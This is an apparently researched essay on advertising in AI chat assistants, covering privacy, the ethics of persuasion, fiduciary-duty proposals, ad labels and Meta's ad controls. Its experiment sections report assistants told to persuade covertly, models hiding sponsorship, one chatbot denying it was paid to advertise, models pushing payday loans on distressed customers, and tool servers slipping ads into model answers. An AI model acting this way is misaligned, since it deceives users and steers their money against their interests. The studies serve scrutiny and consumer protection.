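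Google's method can link an ad to advice even if no advertiser has influenced the advice. If the summary tells a woman with a sore back that an old mattress may be to blame, a mattress ad can appear because the summary mentioned mattresses, even though she didn't. Meta's method makes the link harder to see. A woman who tells its assistant that she sleeps badly might get a mattress ad on Instagram two days later, with nothing to remind her of the chat.

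Information about chats also reaches outside companies. The Spanish research institute IMDEA found that six of nine AI chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. A title such as "Help with overdue rent" can reveal a good deal about a user, though the finding doesn't establish that anyone used the titles to choose ads.

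Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has deliberately stayed out of consumer advertising and sells mainly to businesses, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

### Why advertising in a conversation may be different

People tell assistants things that other advertising systems have to infer. OpenAI itself tells advertisers that users explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". Communicate Online gives the example of a family holiday, where a search may show that someone wants a hotel, but a chatbot conversation may show her budget, her dislike of long flights and the two destinations she is choosing between.

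People can tell an AI assistant about their circumstances directly. This weakens one of the main reasons for doubting that AI-driven advertising manipulates people in new ways, which is that software is poor at reading people. A man four days from payday might tell an assistant that he is $212 short and hasn't told his wife, so no system needs to infer his distress from visits to his bank's website. But these details don't necessarily reveal his biases, such as whether he would overlook the total cost of a loan.

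A second difference is that the company giving the advice also earns money from the seller. Ads in an Instagram feed appear between photographs of friends, whereas a company whose assistant helps a woman decide whether she needs a new mattress may profit if she buys one. CIPPIC calls the advertiser a "second customer" and expects the advertiser's interests to prevail over the user's in the end because the advertiser brings in more money. The company could influence the woman without putting an ad in the answer, through the order of the options, the way it describes them or what it leaves out.

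An AI assistant could answer every question honestly and still steer the conversation towards shopping. For example, after explaining the causes of back pain, it might offer to compare mattresses. The offer could be useful, and it would also create a place for an ad.

Newspapers have long had a similar conflict of interest when they review their advertisers' products, but their reviews are public, whereas an assistant advises one person at a time.

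Schneier and his co-author emphasise that an assistant can respond to a person's particular questions and worries. They compare this to talking with a textbook's author instead of reading the book. Political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this, since a conversation persuaded people more than a short written message did. Schneier and his co-author also cite a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. The review is evidence that an assistant could be as persuasive as a salesman, but it doesn't show that the assistant's influence is of a new kind.

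The last argument that advertising in AI assistants differs in kind is that people may be unable to separate the ad from the answer. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. Participants weren't sure whether a product appeared because somebody had paid or because it was in the model's training data. Some tried telling the chatbot to stop advertising. Later experiments measure how often people notice such ads and how much the ads influence them.

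Suppose an assistant would recommend a certain mattress in 20 of every 100 answers, and a payment raises this to 25. All 25 recommendations may be sensible, and 20 of the people would have received the same one without the payment. A woman who gets one of these answers cannot tell whether hers is one of the five that the payment produced. A television viewer doesn't have this problem, because she knows the whole commercial is there to sell her something.

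### Salesmen, search ads and free access

Human salespeople already do much of what an AI sales agent does. A mattress salesman asks about a customer's back, works out what she can afford and has an answer when she says the mattress is too firm. He earns a commission and may be charming. Few people think he manipulates her just by doing these things, so it is hard to see why an AI agent that did the same would be manipulating her.

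The comparison with a salesman works well for a sponsored agent, because in both cases the customer knows whose interests the other party serves and can leave. But the salesman gets tired, has other customers to serve and may feel ashamed of frightening someone into a purchase. The agent can talk for as long as the customer likes, at any hour, and the mattress maker can change what it says to every customer with a single instruction. Calo called this combination of personal attention and mass reach the systemization of the personal.

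A sponsored recommendation from an AI assistant resembles a doctor's recommendation of a drug he is secretly paid to promote, since the patient believes that he is advising her. People objected to such payments long before AI, so the wrong isn't new, but it differs from the ones critics usually found in television advertising. Unlike most shop assistants, an AI assistant might also help a user with her tax return, her mother's illness and a letter to her landlord, and the trust she forms there may carry over to its advice on mattresses.

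A labelled ad chosen by topic looks most like a search ad, because in both cases someone types a question with a commercial side and sees a marked ad related to it. Digiday's *'Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place'* points out that paying by the click makes the two structurally similar, although OpenAI was still asking advertisers for their experimental budgets, not their search budgets. Even The New Republic's hostile *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* finds the ad boxes familiar and banal, and worries more about what will replace them.

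Early results also give little sign that conversation makes people unusually easy to sell to. Shops earned $0.89 per visit from a ChatGPT ad, compared with $2.45 per visit from a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). To match its results on Google, an advertiser could pay only about $0.26 per ChatGPT click, but one known account paid $1.72. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the ads drew a reasonable number of clicks and that the problems came after people clicked.

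These figures measure sales per visit, not lift (the additional purchases the ads caused). OpenAI is still improving its matching. It cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but OpenAI chose this example, and one successful customer is weaker evidence than a comparison across shops.

Advertising also affects who pays for the service. OpenAI says that ads help it keep the Free and Go plans fast and reliable (Go costs $8 a month in the United States). DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* explains that before the ads, paying subscribers covered the cost of free users. A ban on ads might protect some people from a bad purchase but leave others with a worse assistant or none.

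Ji and colleagues examine this trade-off in a mathematical model of a company with no competitors. Ads make the service less valuable to users, but they can make it profitable to serve people who would otherwise get nothing useful. In the model, some people on fully ad-funded plans therefore gain, while those on partly ad-funded plans lose. More surprisingly, subscribers who see no ads also lose.

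Suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and the middle plan, which costs $8, at $14. The middle plan would leave her $6 better off than having no plan, so the company can charge her at most $24 for the ad-free plan. At any higher price, she would switch. If ads make the middle plan worth only $11 to her, it leaves her $3 better off, and the company can charge $27 for the same ad-free service.

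In some versions of the model, users do best overall when ads are limited rather than banned or unrestricted. OpenAI has competitors, so its prices may not follow this pattern. Still, the model shows why free access is a better defence of some ads than of others. A sponsored recommendation pays for the assistant by making its advice less reliable, and the people who get that advice are those who can't afford another plan.

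### Whether an assistant should owe its user loyalty

If the problem is that conversational AI advises the user while also working for the seller, one remedy is to hold it to a fiduciary standard, as Erickson (2026) proposes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in another person's best interests, and doctors, lawyers and investment advisers often have one. The law imposes it when people must rely on an expert whose advice they can't easily check. It forbids the expert to profit at their expense without their consent, but doesn't require perfect advice.

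Under Erickson's proposal, an assistant would have to act in good faith for the user, deal openly with conflicts of interest and protect what the user confides. In his example, which is close to the payday loan case, a user asks for advice on small-business loans from an assistant whose platform has taken money from payday lenders. The assistant would have to disclose the money, and if the conflict could seriously harm the user, it might decline to answer and explain why. Erickson suggests deciding what to disclose by asking whether a reasonable person would think the assistant's owners, funding or political incentives compromised it.

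Earlier proposals, such as the legal scholar Jack Balkin's, focused on the power that platforms gain from holding people's information. Erickson bases the duty on design, arguing that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it makes software talk like an attentive adviser. This explains why a company might owe more to users of an assistant than to users of a search engine with the same data. But companies could then argue that they owe nothing to users of a plainer, less friendly assistant, even if its advice is equally biased.

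Erickson considers several objections:

- **A tool can't be loyal.** Nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson answers that the duty could fall on the company, and that a hammer doesn't offer personal guidance on every part of someone's life.
- **The standard isn't feasible.** He replies that law firms and medical practices manage to meet it. But a lawyer has a limited number of clients and usually charges them, whereas ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom can ask about anything. Deciding what serves each person's interests would be much harder.
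- **A loyal assistant might be overbearing.** It could refuse to discuss vapes because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks it should give the information and mention the risks, as a good adviser would, and refuse only in extreme cases. He accepts that the line is difficult to draw.

The duty would not obviously forbid labelled ads, since users can see that somebody has paid for them. It would probably forbid showing a man an ad for a ruinous loan because he had just told the assistant he couldn't pay his rent, since that would use what he confided against him. An undisclosed sponsored recommendation would clearly breach the duty.

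Disclosed recommendations are a harder case. If the platform discloses that the mattress maker pays it, the woman knows there is a conflict of interest, but not whether the payment changed the answer she received. CIPPIC would therefore also require companies to build the system that writes answers separately from the one that sells ads, with independent audits.

### How the older arguments apply

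Holmen's defence of personalised advertising covers most labelled ads. The system responds to a need the customer has just revealed, as a shop assistant does when he offers laces to a man buying shoes, and she can see from the label that someone wants to sell her something. The defence is weaker when the ad depends on a chat from last month or on a customer list, because she can't see that from the label. Calo's worry about people's weak moments also applies once advertisers pay for outcomes. If frightened people borrow more often, a system that predicts who will take out a loan can favour a lender's ad in conversations with them, as the delivery system did on the 24th.

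The complaint about hidden influence mostly fails for a sponsored agent, since the user has clicked on an ad and knows whom the agent represents. Yeung's account of the hypernudge applies better, because the agent can change its approach after every reply, so feedback that took days in a feed can take minutes. Crisp's question also remains open, because someone can know that she is talking to a seller and still buy for reasons she wouldn't accept as good ones.

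A sponsored recommendation comes closest to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation. The payment is hidden, and the method relies on the user's assumption that the assistant is working for her. But it needn't use personal data. An assistant could recommend the same mattress to everyone who asked, which would be generic advertising. Holmen would then be right that personalisation isn't what makes it wrong, but the recommendation would still fail his own standard of transparency, because the user doesn't know that anyone is trying to influence her. Benn and Lazar's structural objection also applies, since a company that slightly changed its assistant's answers could shift the choices of a large population without any one person noticing.

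When a company uses chat data to target ads elsewhere, the ads may be no more manipulative than any others in the feed, but the profile used to target them can now contain things that people said in confidence. Holmen set privacy aside, so his arguments don't defend this practice. Calo's idea of disclosure ratcheting does apply, and more directly than it did in 2014. An assistant that people enjoy talking to may get them to reveal far more than the software he imagined would, and a firm that sells ads elsewhere has a reason to keep them talking.

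## Experiments on how far AI assistants steer purchases

No major company is known to sell recommendations inside its assistant's answers, so researchers have built their own assistants and instructed them to promote sponsored products. Their experiments measure how often people choose those products, how often people notice the promotion, and how far a language model favours a sponsor at the user's expense.

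Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the experiment closest to ordinary shopping, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Two of them had worked on the experiment in which GPT-4 debated people, but this time the team recorded which products people chose instead of asking for their opinions.

### How 2,012 readers chose a book

The participants were Americans who read ebooks at least one or two days a week. Each searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, costing $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive free after the study. The researchers' software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in one of five settings:

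1. *Search placement:* A search page put sponsored books at the top of the results, without a label.
2. *Chat placement:* An AI assistant showed its recommendations in a row that participants could swipe through. Sponsored books came first, but the assistant gave every book its original description.
3. *Persuasion:* The layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
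4. *Persuasion with labels:* The researchers also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and put the word "Sponsored" beside them.
5. *Concealed persuasion:* The researchers told the assistant to persuade people without letting them notice.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of their answers that were correct, with anyone who noticed no bias scoring zero.

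| Setting | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants who used the assistant picked one 4.4 percentage points more often than those who used the search page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instructing the assistant to persuade added another 34.4 points, so the persuasion changed the choice of about one participant in three. The effect was about the same for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

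Readers chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the chat assistant tried to persuade them as when it only placed the books in the chat, whereas the median lift in the Facebook experiments was 6% for outcomes close to a sale. Much of this gap comes from the difference in task. An ad in a feed has to sell a mattress, for example, to someone who was looking at photographs of her friends. The readers had come to choose a book, paid nothing for it and had several similar options, so a small push could determine which one they chose.

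The experiment also didn't compare the AI assistant with a human bookseller or a search page with persuasive descriptions. A bookseller given the same instruction might have done as well. The results therefore show that an AI assistant can sell effectively, but not that it sells better than older methods.

The assistant also succeeded without matching products to customers, since the software chose the sponsored books at random. Salvi and colleagues think a real advertiser could do better by matching them, which is plausible but untested here. The result is a problem for the difference view because it suggests that an assistant can steer many people without the stored profiles that Calo and others worried about. It also challenges anyone who takes the small effects of tailoring as proof that AI advertising is weak.

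### Running down the alternatives

The researchers searched the transcripts for eleven persuasion strategies and compared how often the assistants used each one for sponsored books and for other books. Praise, in the form of superlatives and emotional language, was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. Personalisation, such as linking a book to the reader's tastes, was 65 points more common, and outright false claims were only 3 points more common.

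The assistants also described unsponsored books less favourably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. On average, the assistants wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

Using more caveats about the alternatives was associated with a 20.9-point higher chance that the participant chose a sponsored book, the largest increase for any strategy. The increase was 18.9 points for dull descriptions of the alternatives and 11.8 for personalisation. This ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The associations also do not show that the strategies caused the choices. The model chose its strategy during the conversation, so it may have used more caveats with people who were already easy to persuade.

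Even so, the pattern is useful for thinking about manipulation. Suppose the woman with the sore back asks an assistant to compare three mattresses. It writes a paragraph about how well the sponsored one supports the spine, then says that another is "decent, though some people find it warm" and that the third "does the job". Every statement may be true, and she can weigh each one. But she doesn't know that the assistant mentions drawbacks only for mattresses whose makers haven't paid, so, like Othello, she is reasoning from evidence that someone else has arranged.

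An assistant could do this to every customer in the same way, as could any shop assistant on commission.

### How many people noticed

Participants' main difficulty was noticing the promotion at all. In the persuasion setting, only 22.3% reported any bias, though 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When the assistant tried to hide what it was doing, the share who reported bias fell to 14.6%.

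When the assistant tried to conceal its persuasion, it used fewer caveats and less personalisation, and the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 20.5 percentage points lower than with open persuasion. The share was still much higher than with placement alone.

The labels' effect on choices, a fall from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. The researchers also ran the two settings a couple of weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment. The detection score of 35.1% probably understates how many people saw the labels, because someone who read "Sponsored", thought it fair and reported no bias would have scored zero.

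A smaller study looked at ads within ordinary chatbot conversations. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), the first version of *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues told 179 Americans that they were testing a chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. They used a chatbot without ads, one that worked ads into its replies, or one that worked ads in and showed a "Sponsored" link in the corner. Some people in each group used GPT-3.5 and others the more capable GPT-4o.

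The ad system worked much as a commercial one might. A language model identified the topic of the conversation and inferred the user's demographics, interests and personality from their messages. The software then picked one of ten products listed for that topic, and the chatbot worked it into its reply. For example, a user who asked for a diet and exercise plan might see a suggestion to track calories with a particular app.

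In each group that was shown ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the links in the ads for sources. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four people clicked on it.

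Participants rated GPT-4o's replies as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled ads than when they contained none, perhaps because naming a product made the advice look better informed. Ratings fell when the ads were labelled. Once participants learned that the chatbot had been inserting ads, many called it manipulative or intrusive. One had asked it whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it had said no.

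Tang and Shin (2026) also report, in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks. Many participants still preferred the chatbot with ads, so users can't rely on a drop in quality to detect them.

These findings are weaker evidence about purchases than the book experiment. Each of the six combinations of ads and model had only about 30 people, and just seven participants clicked on any link in the replies. Tang and Shin write that the chatbot influenced people's choices of products, but the evidence they describe is self-reported. The study also had no group with ads that ignored the user's profile, so it can't show whether personalisation helped. Its results on detection, though, match those of the book experiment, even though participants had many chances to notice the ads, which appeared in almost every reply where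 a product was remotely relevant.

### Whether the readers were worse off

After choosing a book, participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues could keep it or take $1 instead. Depending on the setting, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the assistant had really convinced participants, since people talked into a book they didn't want should have been more likely to take the dollar.

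This is some evidence that the persuasion did participants little harm. But most people preferred $1 to a book that cost about seven times as much, and in a pilot, nearly everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. So most participants can't have cared much which book they got, which may be why they were so easy to steer. People choosing a mortgage might be harder to persuade.

The sponsored books were also chosen at random from a catalogue of well-regarded titles, so on average they suited readers about as well as the others. Even an assistant indifferent to its users' interests could have recommended them without harming those users. That would change if the sponsors most willing to pay sold worse or more expensive products.

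Only minutes after hearing the sales talk, participants also decided whether to keep the book, and the talk may have raised their opinion of it. A better test would be to ask them a month later whether they had read the book and whether they were glad they had chosen it. People who used the assistant were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they weren't more confident that the book suited them or more likely to expect to read it.

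The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them change their minds. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points with search placement (which could be chance), 3.2 points with chat placement, and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion settings. Since about 35% had kept their book before this, a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them gave it up.

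This comes close to an experiment on Aylsworth's test, which asks whether someone would have resisted the process behind her desire if she had paid attention to it. About six in seven participants stood by their choice after learning how the assistant had influenced it. But someone could resent the sales talk and still want to read the book, so keeping it doesn't show that they accepted the method.

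The fall was also 5 points among people who had seen labels and a warning. They already knew that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, so they may have been reacting to the researchers' description of the study as research on manipulation. If so, part of the fall in the other settings may have the same cause.

Calo looks for a clear conflict between the firm's interests and the customer's, and by that standard most of these readers have little ground for complaint. Susser and colleagues would still object, at least in the settings without labels, because the assistant interfered with people's decision-making without their knowledge. The keep-or-cash choice can't settle that disagreement, since it measures only how much people valued what they got.

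Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't spending their own money, that results for ebooks may not hold for electronics or financial products, and that a single session can't show whether people become more trusting or more suspicious of an assistant with longer use.

### When the sponsored product costs twice as much

The sponsored books were no worse for readers than the alternatives. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what language models do when the sponsored product is clearly worse for the user. Simulated customers asked a travel assistant to recommend a flight. The assistant had two to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The booking company's instructions encouraged it to favour certain airlines, which paid a commission, but left the decision to the model.

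Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models released since then may behave differently, but the range matters more than any one figure because it shows that models given the same instruction can differ widely in how often they recommend the more expensive option.

The models also adapted to customers' apparent wealth without being asked to. On average they recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of customers whose messages suggested that they were well off, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. One could defend this because an extra few hundred dollars does less harm to a rich traveller, though she would presumably still prefer the cheaper flight. In another test, some models did the reverse. When a customer asked to book a particular airline, Llama 4 Maverick,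 if it reasoned before answering, brought up a sponsored alternative 53% of the time for customers who seemed poor and 31% of the time for those who seemed well off.

This kind of personalisation doesn't need a profile or a delivery system. The customer mentions her job, and the model changes its recommendation. She would have no way of knowing that it had changed, because she sees only her own answer.

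In that second test, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, but all the models sometimes suggested a sponsored flight. GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. Here too, the models misled mostly by leaving things out. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but on average the models didn't reveal the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they brought up a sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it also almost never mentioned that the airline was a sponsor.

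When the booking company instructed the models to put the customer first, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still recommended it some of the time. GPT-5.1 often did so more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

These experiments used only simulated customers, so they show what a model offers but not whether people accept it, which the book experiment measured. Wu and colleagues also used only instructions to steer the models. A company that trained its model to favour sponsors might get stronger or less visible effects.

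### Repeating the flight experiment

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten models that anyone can download. The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, and the two OpenAI models in 53%, so the main finding holds for a largely different set of models. As in the original tests, customers who seemed well off got more sponsored recommendations, and this was true for all ten downloadable models.

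In a separate test with GPT-3.5, raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from between 10% and 15% to around 90%. Raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. The model's recommendations seemed to depend much more on whether the customer could afford the flight than on how much the company would earn.

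The repetition also shows that the exact percentages depend heavily on which model classifies the replies. In both studies a language model classified many of the replies, and Maier and colleagues tried three models in this role. On the same replies, the share counted as sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%. The share of all replies counted as hiding sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. The finding that many models favour sponsors still holds, but the 65% figure for undisclosed sponsorship is less certain.

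The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message, of a kind any customer could write. In no more than thirty tokens (roughly twenty words), it asked the assistant to put all the flights in a neutral table and then choose the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the ten downloadable models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The least responsive model still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. Telling the assistant to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors worked nearly as well, but asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less reliable.

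This is encouraging, but the title overstates the table's effect. The request also told the assistant how to decide, and asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule worked almost as well without any table. This approach suits flights because the choice depends mostly on price. The woman with the sore back doesn't want the cheapest acceptable mattress if she can't tell which ones are acceptable, and the assistant could still influence which ones she considers acceptable.

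The models in this test also had only a mild instruction to favour sponsors. Nobody has shown that the same request would work against an assistant told to persuade people and hide that it is doing so, like the one in the book experiment. A customer who doesn't suspect anything also has no particular reason to add the request.

### A payday lender and a customer in trouble

Both studies included a case much like that of the man who runs out of money before payday. A customer describes serious financial trouble and asks for advice, and the assistant's instructions encourage it to promote payday lenders. In the original study, the model was instructed to do so when "necessary for the user's benefit", so it could easily refuse and still be following the instruction.

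Wu and colleagues tried this with ten models. Nine recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%. In the repetition, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000.

The second set of figures may be somewhat too high. Maier and colleagues searched the replies for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that this affected fewer than 2%. Thirty is too few to be sure, because the true rate could be as high as 10% even if they found no mistakes. But an error rate of 10% wouldn't change the conclusion.

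Maier and colleagues treat harmful products as the exception to their remedy, because someone desperate for money is in no position to shop around. This is reasonable, but they tested their short requests only on flights. A borrower who asked for a table of total repayments might get better advice, though he would have to think of asking when he was least able to.

Claude almost always refused to make such recommendations, so they aren't inevitable. They depend on how a company trains its model and what instructions the model then gets.

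### What assistants on the market are known to do

In all these experiments, researchers either told a model to favour sponsors or built ads into its answers. There is no public evidence that the big commercial assistants have such instructions. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' documents as of May 2026 and found that ads were generally labelled and separate from the assistant's answer. No company disclosed letting advertisers pay to change the answer's text. Perplexity said that advertisers couldn't pay to appear among its related products.

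The August audit found the same layout in ChatGPT, according to Communicate Online. Of the five settings in the book experiment, chat placement is the closest to this layout, and it had only a small effect. Even that may overstate the effect of a labelled box, because the book assistant itself presented the sponsored titles as recommendations. The 61.2% figure measures what companies could do with their assistants, not the effect of the ads now in ChatGPT.

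Some products separate ads from answers less cleanly. Microsoft says that Copilot introduces its ads with an "ad voice", which explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Google can place ads within its AI Overviews in some markets, as well as above and below them. The sponsored agents that OpenAI is testing are closer still to the experiments, because an advertiser writes instructions for an AI that talks to customers. The book experiment with labels is a rough comparison, but readers there relied on one assistant to guide them through a whole catalogue, whereas a sponsored agent represents a single company.

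Subtler influence on the answers themselves would be harder to detect. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

Influence = chance that the product is recommended or chosen with the commercial intervention − chance without it

Salvi and colleagues could calculate this difference (61.2% − 26.8% = 34.4 points) because they ran the same assistant with and without the instruction to persuade. Outsiders see only the version that a company has released. They can count how often an assistant praises a sponsor's mattress, but if it is instead lukewarm about competitors' mattresses, there is no ad to count, and they would need to compare it with a version without the sponsor.

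Paid content can also reach an AI assistant whose maker sells no ads. Assistants increasingly use outside tools, such as a shop's product search, through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 public servers offering such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads the servers returned had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. Many tools also returned different ads when the researchers asked where to buy something instead of just naming it.

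The assistant reads these ads before writing its answer, so the user sees the label only if the assistant passes it on. A labelled ad can also affect the answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of twelve models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

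Labels may still affect which products models choose. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which shopping agents were less likely to select a product when it was marked as sponsored. Both findings can be true, since an ad could make a model more likely to choose a product while its label partly offsets that effect. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded only what the tools sent to the assistant, so it isn't known how often these ads change the advice people get, or how often anyone tells them about it.

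## Whether labels, user controls and the law protect people

Labels did little to change what people chose in the AI book experiment, and on ordinary websites many readers never notice them. Most research on this concerns native advertising, ads that imitate the articles or posts around them. Such ads are older than the web, and in 1912 Congress required American newspapers to mark paid articles as advertisements because readers could mistake them for news.

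In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news page with an article that an advertiser had paid for, and varied the wording and position of its label. Only 17 people (7%) recognised the article as advertising. Labels worked better when they said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when they used vaguer words such as "brand voice", and better in the middle or at the bottom of the page than at the top. Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski later repeated the test on more than 700 American adults, and fewer than one in ten recognised the ad.

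These figures don't apply to every ad on the web. A paid article is about the hardest kind of ad to recognise, and a picture of a mattress with a price and a button is much easier. In a small test that staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in 2017, clearer labels also helped more people recognise search ads and native ads, though some still missed them.

Sellers have a reason to avoid clear labels, because people who recognised the ad in *Going Native* tended to think less of it. Ji and colleagues cite a similar finding for AI assistants, where an ad label on a product that users had asked about made them see the assistant as less neutral and trust it less. A company that earns money from ads therefore does best with a label that satisfies the rules but that few people notice.

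The failure of these labels supports the parity view, since a paid article is the same for everyone who opens the page. Even a label that everybody reads shows only that someone has paid. The woman with the sore back can see the word "Sponsored" above the mattress ad without learning that she was shown it because of her searches. Holmen's two kinds of transparency don't cover that reason either. She can find it only in the platform's own explanations.

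### Whether Meta's ad controls work

Facebook lets users mark an advertising topic "See less". It promises that they "won't get as many ads about that topic" and that advertisers can't target them based on their interest in it. Castleman and Korolova tested the promise in early 2024 with 201 Facebook users. They chose parenting and body weight as topics because ads about them can distress some people, such as those with a history of disordered eating.

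Each participant shared eight ads from their feed, then seven more in each of two later rounds, about a week apart. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a random half of each group to mark their topic "See less". The table shows the average share of ads about the topic, with loosely related ads counting as half.

| Topic and group | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
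| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Body weight, no change | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |
| Body weight, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |

The researchers caused some of the increases themselves by asking participants who had seen no related ads to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers. This imitated someone who is tired of diet ads but still looks at diet sites. Facebook's promise does not exclude such people.

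Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, because the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. Their figures are also consistent with a partial effect. The share of parenting ads fell by 2.4 percentage points among people who used the control and rose by 6.1 points among those who didn't, and ads about body weight rose less among people who used it. Only 74 people used the control, and nobody shared more than 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But a benefit of that size would still disappoint most users, because a week after asking to see fewer ads about body weight, people were seeing three times as many as before.

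The control may also work worst for people who most closely match a topic's usual audience. Among participants who marked parenting "See less", the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45, but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. The groups were small, the result is weaker after a correction for multiple tests, and there was no similar pattern for body weight. If the result holds, the control may not reduce parenting ads for a woman who has lost a pregnancy, because her age and browsing may resemble those of a new mother.

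The researchers also collected the "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation for each of 3,868 ads. They looked closely at local ads, such as those for houses in one town, because where the user lives should be among the reasons for showing them. In 67% of cases the explanation gave only generic facts, for instance that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

Castleman and Korolova think automated targeting causes both failures. An ad's explanation lists what the advertiser chose, which is very little when Advantage+ picks the audience. "See less" stops advertisers from selecting people by an interest, so it does little if they leave the selection to Advantage+. The researchers couldn't see which ads used Advantage+, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the problem has probably grown, since Meta made automation the default for many campaigns in 2025.

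Meta has since agreed, after a dispute with the European Commission, to offer users in the European Union a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalised ads from January 2026. This version limits the data that the delivery system can use, so it doesn't depend on advertisers naming an interest. It still doesn't tell users why they got a particular ad.

### Public archives of ads

Ads delivered to individuals also lack the public scrutiny that television commercials get. In Britain, an industry body called Clearcast reviews most commercials before broadcast. Nobody outside the platform could check fifty captions that each reach different people, unless the platform published them.

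Meta and other platforms now keep searchable public archives of the ads they run, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires such archives of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each entry must include the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria used to target it. A journalist who was never shown the mattress maker's 3 a.m. ad could therefore find its claim that "Every bad night damages your heart", and a cardiologist could dispute it.

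An ad archive lets people once again scrutinise what an ad claims, but it does much less to show who receives it. If the mattress maker asked the platform only to target adults in Ireland, the entry will list only that, even if the delivery system showed the caption that played on fear mostly to people browsing at 3 a.m. To expose that pattern, the platform would have to publish results by hour and by type of user, or let researchers run their own tests.

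Platforms don't always provide even what the law requires. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its ad archive. The Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harm from their advertising systems work.

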